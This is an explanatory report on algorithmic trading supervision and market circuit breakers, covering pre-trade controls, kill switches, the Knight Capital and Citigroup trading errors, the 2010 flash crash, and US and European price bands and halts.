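| Nine EU countries | May 2013 | All trading by HFT firms | Value traded in 100 shares | 24% | Bouveret and colleagues |
| Nine EU countries | May 2013 | Trading by firms with fast orders in a share | Value traded in 100 shares | 43% | Bouveret and colleagues |
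| United States | Published 2016 | HFT | Share volume | About 55% | Congressional Research Service |
| United States | 2017 | All algorithmic trading | Not specified | 90% (a guess) | TABB analyst, in Taipei Times |
| 24 European countries | 2018–2019 | HFT | Share volume on trading venues | About 60% | ESMA |
| 24 European countries | Late 2019 | All algorithmic trading | Derivatives trades on trading venues | About 30% | ESMA |
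| Hedge funds surveyed by The TRADE | 2025 | Respondents using algorithms for over half their trading by value | Survey respondents | About 63% | Cocksedge |

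## How trading firms supervise their algorithms

Trading algorithms can trade too fast for people to check every order. A person who took five seconds per order could approve about 5,800 in an eight-hour day. When a program malfunctioned at the US broker Knight Capital in August 2012, it completed more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Trading firms therefore have people test and approve a program before it goes live. Once it is running, software checks each order against limits that people have set, and staff watch the trading during the day and can stop it.

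The main US law on how trading firms supervise their algorithms is the Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, including those that let customers use their access. The EU sets out its detailed requirements in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and the UK has kept its own version since leaving the EU.

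The EU rules cover most professional trading. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which gives non-binding guidance to national regulators, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception. The rules apply even when a trader approves each order, because a program has still chosen the order's price, size or timing.

### Testing and sign-off

A European Commission regulation requires EU firms to have clear methods for developing and testing a trading algorithm before they deploy or substantially update it, and a designated person must authorise the release. People decide what the program should do, which situations to test and whether the results are good enough. Software runs the tests and can keep an unapproved version off the live system.

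Standard tests include conformance testing, which checks that the program works properly with a trading venue's systems, and stress testing, which checks whether the firm's own systems can cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months. If the busiest day had 3 million messages, the systems would have to handle 6 million.

It can be hard to tell which updates need a new test. ESMA suggests considering one when a firm changes how a program splits orders, uses it in a new market, alters its kill switch or retrains a machine-learning model. Small adjustments can also add up. If a firm raised a program's maximum order size by 3 per cent every week, no single change would look important, but after a year the maximum would be more than four and a half times as large.

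In the United States, people involved in designing, developing or significantly modifying trading algorithms at brokers must register, under a rule listed in FINRA's guidance page *Market Access Rule*. The EU regulation also requires compliance staff, who check that the firm obeys the law, to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work and to stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details.

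### Checks on each order

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market. People set the limits in advance, and software applies them to every order. The US rule requires controls against orders that would take a customer or the firm past a set credit or capital limit, orders with an erroneous price or size, and duplicate orders. The EU regulation lists limits on an order's price, value and volume, on the number of messages a firm sends, and on how often a strategy can repeat without a person stepping in.

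A price collar blocks orders priced too far from the current price. Suppose the lowest offer for a share is $50.10 and the firm's collar blocks any bid more than 5 per cent above it. The highest bid allowed is then $52.60, so if a trader types $501 by mistake, the order never leaves the firm. But the firm needs a separate size limit to catch an order for a million shares at $50.10 when the trader meant a thousand, because the collar checks only the price.

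Limits on the size of single orders can fail when a program splits a large order into small ones. Suppose an execution algorithm has to buy 100,000 shares in orders of 250, and the firm blocks any single order above 1,000. If a bug stops the program from counting the shares it has already bought, it can send the 250-share order 4,000 times and buy a million shares without any order exceeding the limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the large order, each small one and the running total. Here, a check on the running total would stop the program after 400 orders.

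An exposure limit caps how much the firm could end up holding. The check before each purchase is:

value of shares held + value of open buy orders + value of the new order ≤ limit

If a trading desk with a $10 million limit holds $6 million of shares and has $3.5 million of open buy orders, the software should block a new buy order for $600,000, because it would bring the total to $10.1 million. A system that ignored open orders would calculate a total of $6.6 million and allow the order.

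When an order breaks a limit, a firm's system can apply a hard or a soft block. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block, usually set at a lower limit, shows a warning that the trader can dismiss. EU firms must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones as well. It also recommends requiring an active step to dismiss a warning, such as retyping the order's details, because traders can easily click through a box without reading it.

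Choosing the limits takes judgement, because limits that are too tight block legitimate orders and lead traders to press for exceptions, while loose ones catch only absurd mistakes. ESMA expects a firm's traders, risk managers and compliance staff to set hard limits together, justify them with data, and count how often each limit blocks an order. It also says traders should not be able to get a blocked order through by splitting it into smaller ones.

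### Live monitoring and the kill switch

While an EU firm is sending orders, it must monitor all its algorithmic trading, including clients' trading under its trading code, in real time for signs of disorderly trading. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk manager or another independent team must watch it. ESMA would not count the head of the same trading desk as independent. It would not accept the IT department either, because IT staff lack the powers and tools to challenge a trader.

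Software raises the alerts, but people have to work out which ones matter. *Final Notice* (2024), issued to Citigroup's London arm by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and large investment firms, describes how this went wrong in May 2018. A client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares of one company to Citigroup from another bank, which meant buying and selling the same number at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too big. The monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted 2 million shares before the close, but didn't see the rejected sale until afterwards. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

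The staff on that desk acted on an alert in time, but they took the wrong action. Their system did not show that the two orders belonged together or rank alerts by size, so they dealt with them one after another. The trader hadn't told them about the plan either.

If monitoring reveals a serious problem, the firm may need its kill switch, which cancels unexecuted orders. The European Commission's regulation requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of these orders immediately, at any or all trading venues. A person usually decides when to use the kill switch, and software finds and cancels the orders. A firm can also program the software to stop trading automatically when losses reach a set amount.

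A kill switch cannot undo completed trades. If it only cancels open orders, someone also has to stop the program from sending new ones. If the switch is used by mistake, a market maker that cancels all its orders may be left holding shares it was about to sell, and a fund may miss the price it wanted. Staff who are unsure whether there is a fault or just a busy market therefore have a reason to wait, but the firm may lose more money with every second they do.

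### Annual reviews

EU firms must assess and validate their algorithms, controls and governance every year. ESMA wants them to state whether they comply with each article of the regulation. The risk management function has primary responsibility for the assessment, and senior managers must approve the result. Under the US rule, a broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Software can supply records for these reviews, but people have to judge whether the controls are good enough.

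FINRA's guidance for 2026 lists problems it has found at US brokers. Some set limits that were unreasonable for their business, or couldn't show why they had chosen them. Others had poor procedures for changing limits during the day, including for making sure temporary increases expired. Some relied on several separate control systems without considering what could happen across all of them. For example, five connections to an exchange might each stay within a message limit but together send far too many messages.

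### Outsourced algorithms and AI

Many firms use algorithms that another company wrote or runs. In the EU, the firm remains fully responsible for complying with the rules, and ESMA says the firm's contract with the supplier should let it monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. The firm should also help choose the limits, because a supplier won't know how much risk the firm is willing to take. Brokers that let clients trade through their systems need their own controls on those orders, even if the clients also have controls.

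The EU's trading rules don't specifically mention AI, but ESMA applies the existing duties to it. Compliance staff must understand in general terms how an algorithm works, so ESMA concludes that firms must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithm's decisions. Firms should also consider AI in their annual self-assessments, and their order limits should allow for the full range of forecasts a learned model might produce.

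The EU's AI Act sets separate requirements for some AI systems. It does not currently class algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, but its list of such uses is reviewed every year.

Pre-trade controls suit learned models because firms can apply them without understanding the model. A $10 million limit works the same way whether the order came from a neural network or a spreadsheet. It won't detect manipulation, though, since a program can mislead other traders with small orders at ordinary prices.

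### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight handled about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, took large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges. The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold so that it would stop when the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.

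In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages on eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the omission.

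On 1 August, the first day of the new programme, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic e-mails at about 8.01 a.m. The e-mails named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". The systems sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9.30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but didn't send that information to the router. From 212 parent orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 per parent order.

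Knight had controls, but most of them checked orders before they reached the router, where the fault was. One control capped the price of a purchase at 9.5 per cent above the best offer, with a similar limit for sales. It didn't apply to these 212 orders, because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

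The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Its positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over the 45 minutes, so an automatic block at $2 million could have stopped the trading almost at once. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

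Knight's senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise an alert, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the growing ones came from. Knight had no procedure for this kind of incident and left its technology team to find the fault while the router kept trading.

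In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, so they began making the same error as the eighth. The SEC's order does not identify who stopped the router. Knight lost more than $460 million, and its trading moved prices for other investors. In 37 stocks, Knight made up more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

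The Market Access Rule had already been in force for a year. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule, but in its review it had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked. It had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate without noticing that it mistakenly certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

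Knight had also missed an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could make similar errors. According to the SEC (2013), Knight later paid $12 million to settle the agency's first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings about its controls.

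### Citigroup's London desk, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order system. At 8.54 a.m., the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

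The trader checked the size in a field that calculated it from an outside price feed. The feed was down and the system used a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total.

At 8.56, a box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 visible without scrolling. They included a soft block on baskets above $100 million, but its message didn't give the basket's value because of the missing data. The trader overrode the soft warnings instead of cancelling everything. Hard blocks cancelled 58 of the 349 stock orders. Another box then showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK" to confirm them, and they went to a VWAP algorithm that was due to spread them over the day.

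The table shows what happened to the basket.

| Stage | Stock orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still able to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

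Several controls were missing or too loose. A hard block cancelled any single stock order worth more than $2 billion, but that limit was 34 times the value of the whole basket the trader had meant to sell. London had no hard block on a basket's total value, though Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. By 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, and the same limit in London would have stopped the entire order. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices more volatile, and hadn't reviewed it since.

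The people monitoring the algorithms did not stop the trade either. The staff who normally watched orders from Citigroup's own traders were on leave, and a desk that usually dealt with clients' orders was covering for them. The trading system showed the covering desk the suspensions and 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the desk escalated none of them. While the market fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read newswires to find out why. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9.31, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

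The trader found the mistake. At 9.07, a risk system showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly, when it should have shown a positive one of about $1.1 billion. The trader went back to the order system, saw the error and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 9.10 and 30 seconds. By then, the algorithm had been trading for almost 14 minutes and had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen by just over 4 per cent from its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million.

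The slow schedule helped limit the damage. Only about 0.7 per cent of the $189 billion that reached the algorithm was sold before the trader cancelled, partly because of the suspensions and partly because the algorithm had scheduled most of the orders for later. An order to sell everything immediately would have left much less time to notice the problem.

Within two weeks, Citigroup added a $4 billion hard block on baskets in London, cut the limit for a single stock order to $250 million and returned the price control to 5 per cent. The two UK regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

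### How well the rules work

The case that these rules have made firms safer rests mostly on automatic controls. ESMA and national regulators reviewed EU firms in 2024, following a sudden fall in Nordic markets two years earlier, and found that most had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management. At Citigroup, automatic controls cancelled, rejected or suspended orders worth about 94 per cent of the mistaken basket. Knight had no such control where its router sent orders to the market, and its loss was almost ten times Citigroup's. The two errors were too different to show how much the controls saved, but a $444 billion sale would probably have done more harm without hard blocks or suspensions.

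Critics can object that a firm may comply on paper even if no one there can act in time. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate, and Citigroup had assigned two teams to monitoring. The same EU review found that firms' pre-trade control practices often differed and were not always robust.

Citigroup's internal audits also show that a good score may mean little. In 2018, the firm's auditors rated controls 88 per cent effective in its equities business and 79 per cent effective in the business that later made the $444 billion mistake. They had tested 19 controls in the latter and judged four badly designed, so the score appears to be the share that passed. Such a score can't reflect a control that doesn't exist, like the missing block on a basket's total value. A third audit that year gave only "limited assurance" about electronic trading.

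The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems individually but had not tested how an order passed through all of them. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls between 2018 and 2022. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its own auditors and risk staff identified during that period, but it still lacked the block that would have stopped the trade.

The objection is convincing when applied to live monitoring. At Knight, people saw the problem early but took about 45 minutes to stop it, and made it worse in the meantime. At Citigroup, the official monitors missed the problem, and the person who had caused it stopped it. The objection is weaker when applied to hard blocks, which work even if nobody notices a problem, provided that people have put them in the right place and set sensible limits.

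Both cases came to light because the controls failed, so they can't show how often controls work. Nobody appears to have published a rate of serious trading errors before and after the rules. Counting the orders that a firm's controls block is a poor substitute, because some of those orders are legitimate and one mistake can trigger hundreds of blocks. Unannounced drills would better test whether people can act in time. A firm could plant an error in a realistic simulation, then measure how long its staff took to notice it, identify the program responsible and stop it.

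## How markets halt trading when prices move too fast

A trading firm's limits and kill switches cover only its own orders. Programs at several firms can each stay within their limits and still drive a price down together, because each responds to the others' trades. Exchanges and regulators therefore have circuit breakers, rules that automatically pause trading for everyone when prices move too far. Most of the current US rules date from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices plunged and mostly recovered in about half an hour.

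### How algorithms can destabilise a market together

Suppose a fund wants to sell a large number of contracts, and its execution algorithm sells 9 per cent of whatever volume traded in the previous minute. Other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute, so the algorithm starts by selling 1,800. Market makers' programs buy most of them. To keep their inventory low, these programs quickly sell the contracts on, often to each other, and every resale adds to the volume. If each contract the algorithm sells changes hands k times within the minute, counting the first sale, then

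sales next minute = 0.09 × (20,000 + k × sales this minute)

With k at 6, sales rise from 1,800 to 2,772, then to 3,297, and level off at about 3,900. With k above 11, they never level off. The numbers are invented, but they show how the algorithm can speed up because of trading it caused itself, even with no new long-term buyers.

Prices can fall fast without any program malfunctioning. Market makers lower their bids as their holdings grow, and many firms' systems stop quoting after a large price move or loss. A sale of 2,000 contracts uses up four price steps if there are bids for 500 contracts at each step, but 40 steps if there are bids for only 50. The larger fall can push other market makers past their limits and trigger stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price drops to a chosen level.

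### The crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. Markets were already volatile that day because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2.32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

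The company's algorithm aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that accounted for both.

| Time in New York | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2.32 | The sell program starts. High-frequency traders, other intermediaries, long-term buyers and arbitrageurs absorb the first sales. |
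| 2.41 to 2.44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts that they bought earlier. The E-mini falls by about 3 per cent. |
| 2.45.13 to 2.45.27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls by another 1.7 per cent. |
| 2.45.28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. The futures exchange pauses trading. |
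| 2.45.33 | Trading resumes. The price stabilises and soon begins to recover. |
| 3.08 | The E-mini is back near its level before the fall. |

The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time the exchange's computer stopped matching orders for five seconds. The computer had calculated that filling the waiting stop-loss orders would move the price by more than six index points, or a little over half a per cent. Traders could still send, change or cancel orders during the pause, and the exchange then reopened trading with an auction.

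The pause covered only the futures. Arbitrageurs had been buying E-minis and selling the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many share dealers' systems had stopped automatically, and some shares kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. There were almost no buyers for sell orders, including many stop-loss orders from small investors. Some of these orders traded against stub quotes, prices as low as one cent that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to use them.

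Between 2.40 and 3.00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2.40. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a commissioner at the futures regulator, Chilton (2010) said there was "no one culprit".

### The dispute over the cause

The futures exchange, CME, objected that the program's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 per cent of volume while it was running. But these shares understate the program's importance, because much of the other volume was intermediaries trading back and forth. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses confidential records of every E-mini trade to separate intermediaries from long-term traders, who built up large positions and kept them. From 2.32 until the pause, long-term sellers sold 33,944 more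 contracts than long-term buyers bought. The program sold 35,000 contracts in that time, about as many as the whole imbalance.

Other traders would have behaved differently without the program, so the comparison doesn't prove that it caused the crash. Researchers also disagree about how it traded. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the market-data company Nanex argued that the program never sent orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, found that half of its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available. They also argued that arbitrage between the E-mini and a fund that tracks the S&P 500 may have broken down. If so, buyers of that fund would no longer have helped support the futures price.

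High-frequency traders' role in the crash is harder to determine. Kirilenko and colleagues defined them as the 16 most active accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Even combined, the two groups could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 contracts. Traders who moved in and out of larger positions bought most of the excess contracts, probably while selling shares as a hedge.

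The researchers then compared changes in each group's holdings with price changes, second by second. The slower market makers traded differently during the fall than on the previous three days. The high-frequency traders showed no significant change, but the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test could have missed a real change.

The normal behaviour of high-frequency traders could also make a fall worse. On ordinary days, they made 34 per cent of the purchases that accepted a waiting offer to sell. Their share was 58 per cent just before the price rose and 15 per cent just after. They were apparently buying the last contracts at the old price before slower traders could update their quotes. They did the same with sales before the price fell. When few buyers are left, these sales use up scarce bids.

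Kirilenko and colleagues changed how they described the role of high-frequency traders in the crash. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In a 2014 draft, they said the traders contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the published version, they stress that the traders' pattern of trading did not change. These statements are compatible, since traders can make a crash worse by trading as they usually do.

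In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home near London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud the next year. His program had placed large fake sell orders, but he switched it off about five minutes before the futures pause. His orders may have helped weaken the market, but the selling that continued after he stopped explains the last few minutes of the fall more directly.

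### US price bands for single shares

After the crash, US exchanges introduced pauses for individual shares and then replaced them with a system called limit up/limit down. The SEC approved it in May 2012 to deal with the kind of sudden price moves seen in 2010, according to FINRA's *Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan*, and made it permanent in 2019. It prevents trades outside a band around the share's recent average price:

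band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only if the new average differs from it by at least 1 per cent. For shares above $3, the bands are set 5 per cent from the reference price for companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, two indexes of large companies, and 10 per cent for most others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. For the larger companies, the bands double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day, according to the LULD Plan.

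Suppose a large company's reference price is $50, so its price band runs from $47.50 to $52.50. At 2.15 p.m., heavy selling brings the lowest offer down to $47.50, with 4,000 shares for sale at that price. The stock enters a "limit state", which lasts up to 15 seconds. If buyers take all 4,000 shares or the sellers cancel their offers within that time, trading continues. If any of those shares are still on offer after 15 seconds, the exchange where the company is listed declares a five-minute pause on every US market, according to the NYSE.

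The share then reopens with an auction on its listing exchange, as Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* explains. During the pause, traders might send these orders:

| Possible price | Shares buyers would take | Shares sellers would supply | Shares that could trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48.00 | 20,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| $48.50 | 11,000 | 12,000 | 11,000 |
| $49.00 | 6,000 | 22,000 | 6,000 |

The computer picks $48.50, the price at which the most shares can trade. This becomes the new reference price, and the band moves to about $46.08 to $50.93. If the selling continues, the price can fall to the new lower limit and trading can pause again.

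The bands stop sudden moves but allow slow ones. If a share falls at a steady rate, its average price over the last five minutes is roughly its price two and a half minutes ago. The price therefore has to fall by about 2 per cent a minute to be 5 per cent below the average. A share that loses 30 per cent evenly over a day stays well within the bands.

### Market-wide halts in the United States

A separate rule halts trading in all US shares when the S&P 500 falls too far below its previous day's close. If the index closed at 6,000, the limits for the next day would be:

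| Fall | Index level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt if before 3.25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt if before 3.25 p.m. |
| 20% | 4,800 | Market closes for the day |

The 7 and 13 per cent halts can each happen only once a day. In 2010, the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in a different index, the Dow Jones Industrial Average. The Dow fell by about 9 per cent on 6 May, so it didn't trigger a halt. Even a 10 per cent fall that late in the afternoon would not have stopped trading.

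### Europe's venue-by-venue approach

EU law requires each trading venue to be able to halt or constrain trading after a significant price move, but sets no common percentage. Venues set their own limits, considering how liquid a share is and how much its price normally moves. Many compare the price of the next possible trade with both the last traded price and an earlier reference price, such as the result of the latest auction. If it is too far from either, the venue usually switches the share to an auction for a few minutes.

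A venue can set tight limits for a stable utility company and looser ones for a small biotechnology company. But when one venue pauses a share, others may keep trading it. Major venues must notify regulators of a halt so that the regulators can decide whether to extend it to other venues. Europe has no equivalent of the 7 per cent halt for the whole market, so when Citigroup's mistaken sale hit European shares in May 2022, the main safeguards outside the bank were limits on individual shares at separate exchanges.

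### How the safeguards have performed

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. The S&P 500 fell by about 5 per cent soon after the opening, too little to trigger the market-wide halt, but the price bands caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, according to a research note SEC staff published that December. Most exchange-traded products are funds that hold a basket of assets and trade like a share.

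The pauses appear to have made these funds harder to trade. A market maker normally values a fund by adding up the prices of the shares it holds, and hedges by trading those shares. With many shares paused or not yet open, market makers could do neither reliably, so they offered worse prices or withdrew. One large fund that tracked the S&P 500 briefly fell by about a quarter, roughly five times as much as the index. The bands didn't prevent this because each reopening set a new reference price, and the fund could fall again from there. Exchanges later changed the rules for opening prices and reopening auctions.

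An analysis in the SEC's *White Papers* found that pauses and limit states were common in smaller companies' shares. For large and small companies alike, a high proportion came at the start of the day. A five-minute average is least useful then, because overnight news can change a share's value before there are any new trades to average.

The market-wide halt had its main test in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent limit on four days:

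| Date | Time of halt | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | 5.2% |

None of the falls reached 13 per cent, but on three of these days the index closed below the level at which trading had halted. A halt can still work when prices fall further afterwards, because it gives people time to respond to news and doesn't stop prices from reflecting it. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. But the group's members helped to run the system they were judging, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

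In April 2025, after the United States announced large import tariffs, the S&P 500 fell by 4.8 per cent one day and 6.0 per cent the next without a market-wide halt. Its 9.5 per cent rise on 9 April couldn't trigger one, because the rule for market-wide halts applies only to falls. On 7 April, after stock index futures fell by more than 5 per cent, South Korea's exchange suspended program selling, which there means selling baskets of shares together, for five minutes while other trading continued. This restricts automated orders but doesn't stop every algorithm.

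The prospect of a halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. Investors who need cash that day may sell early if they expect a halt, and if many do so, they push the price towards the level that triggers one. Economists call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which prices become much more volatile as they approach that level, making a halt more likely. They found some support for the model in market data.

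China's experience in January 2016 fits this explanation. A new rule paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of large companies moved by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day if it moved by 7 per cent. On 4 January, the rule's first day, the index was down 7 per cent within minutes of the end of the pause. On 7 January, this happened about two minutes after the pause, when the market had been open for only about a quarter of an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that night. Bad news could have caused the falls, but the two limits were so close together that investors had good reason to rush to sell before the market closed. They have less reason to rush in the US, where the first two limits are six points apart.

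### What people decide during a pause

The five-second futures pause in 2010 was too short for people to do much more than notice it. Programs probably sent most of the orders for the reopening auction, within limits that people had set earlier. A pause of five or 15 minutes gives people time to make decisions.

Staff at a trading firm first need to judge whether the new price is plausible. They look for news about the company, compare the price with related shares and futures, and check that their own data feeds are working. They also check what the firm holds and whether the exchange might cancel the firm's recent trades. On 6 May 2010, staff had to weigh these risks before restarting their systems. Some firms resumed with smaller orders or wider gaps between bids and offers, and others stayed out of the market.

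During a halt, a fund's trader has to decide whether the original instruction still makes sense. If an algorithm is selling a fixed share of the volume, the trader could add a minimum price, slow the selling or cancel the rest of the order. If the trader leaves the instruction unchanged, the algorithm may start selling again when the market reopens.

The reopening auction needs buyers as well as sellers. A fund manager who thinks a $50 share is still worth $49 can offer to buy it at $48.50, which helps stop the fall. But people can do this for only a few stocks or funds at a time. On a morning like 24 August 2015, a desk responsible for 300 paused funds would have had an average of one second per fund during a five-minute pause. Programs would have had to make most of the bids, while staff checked the largest positions and the strangest prices.

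Exchange staff also have some discretion. If the best bid for a US share is below its band but the lowest offer is not at the limit, the share isn't in a limit state, yet it may hardly trade. Under the LULD Plan, the listing exchange may then declare a pause. It may also extend a pause by five minutes.

Officials may later have to decide which trades should stand. The 60 per cent cutoff used in 2010 was simple but harsh on people near it. If a share was at $40 at 2.40 p.m., an investor who sold at $15.90 got the shares back, while one who sold at $16.10 did not. Cancelling trades could also hurt people who had helped to steady the market. A trader who bought at $15 and resold at $39 would lose the purchased shares but still have to deliver on the sale, and might have to buy replacements at $40. Traders who fear this have a reason not to buy just when buyers are needed. In September 2010,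 US exchanges therefore adopted clearer limits for cancelling trades. The SEC approved a ban on stub quotes two months later.
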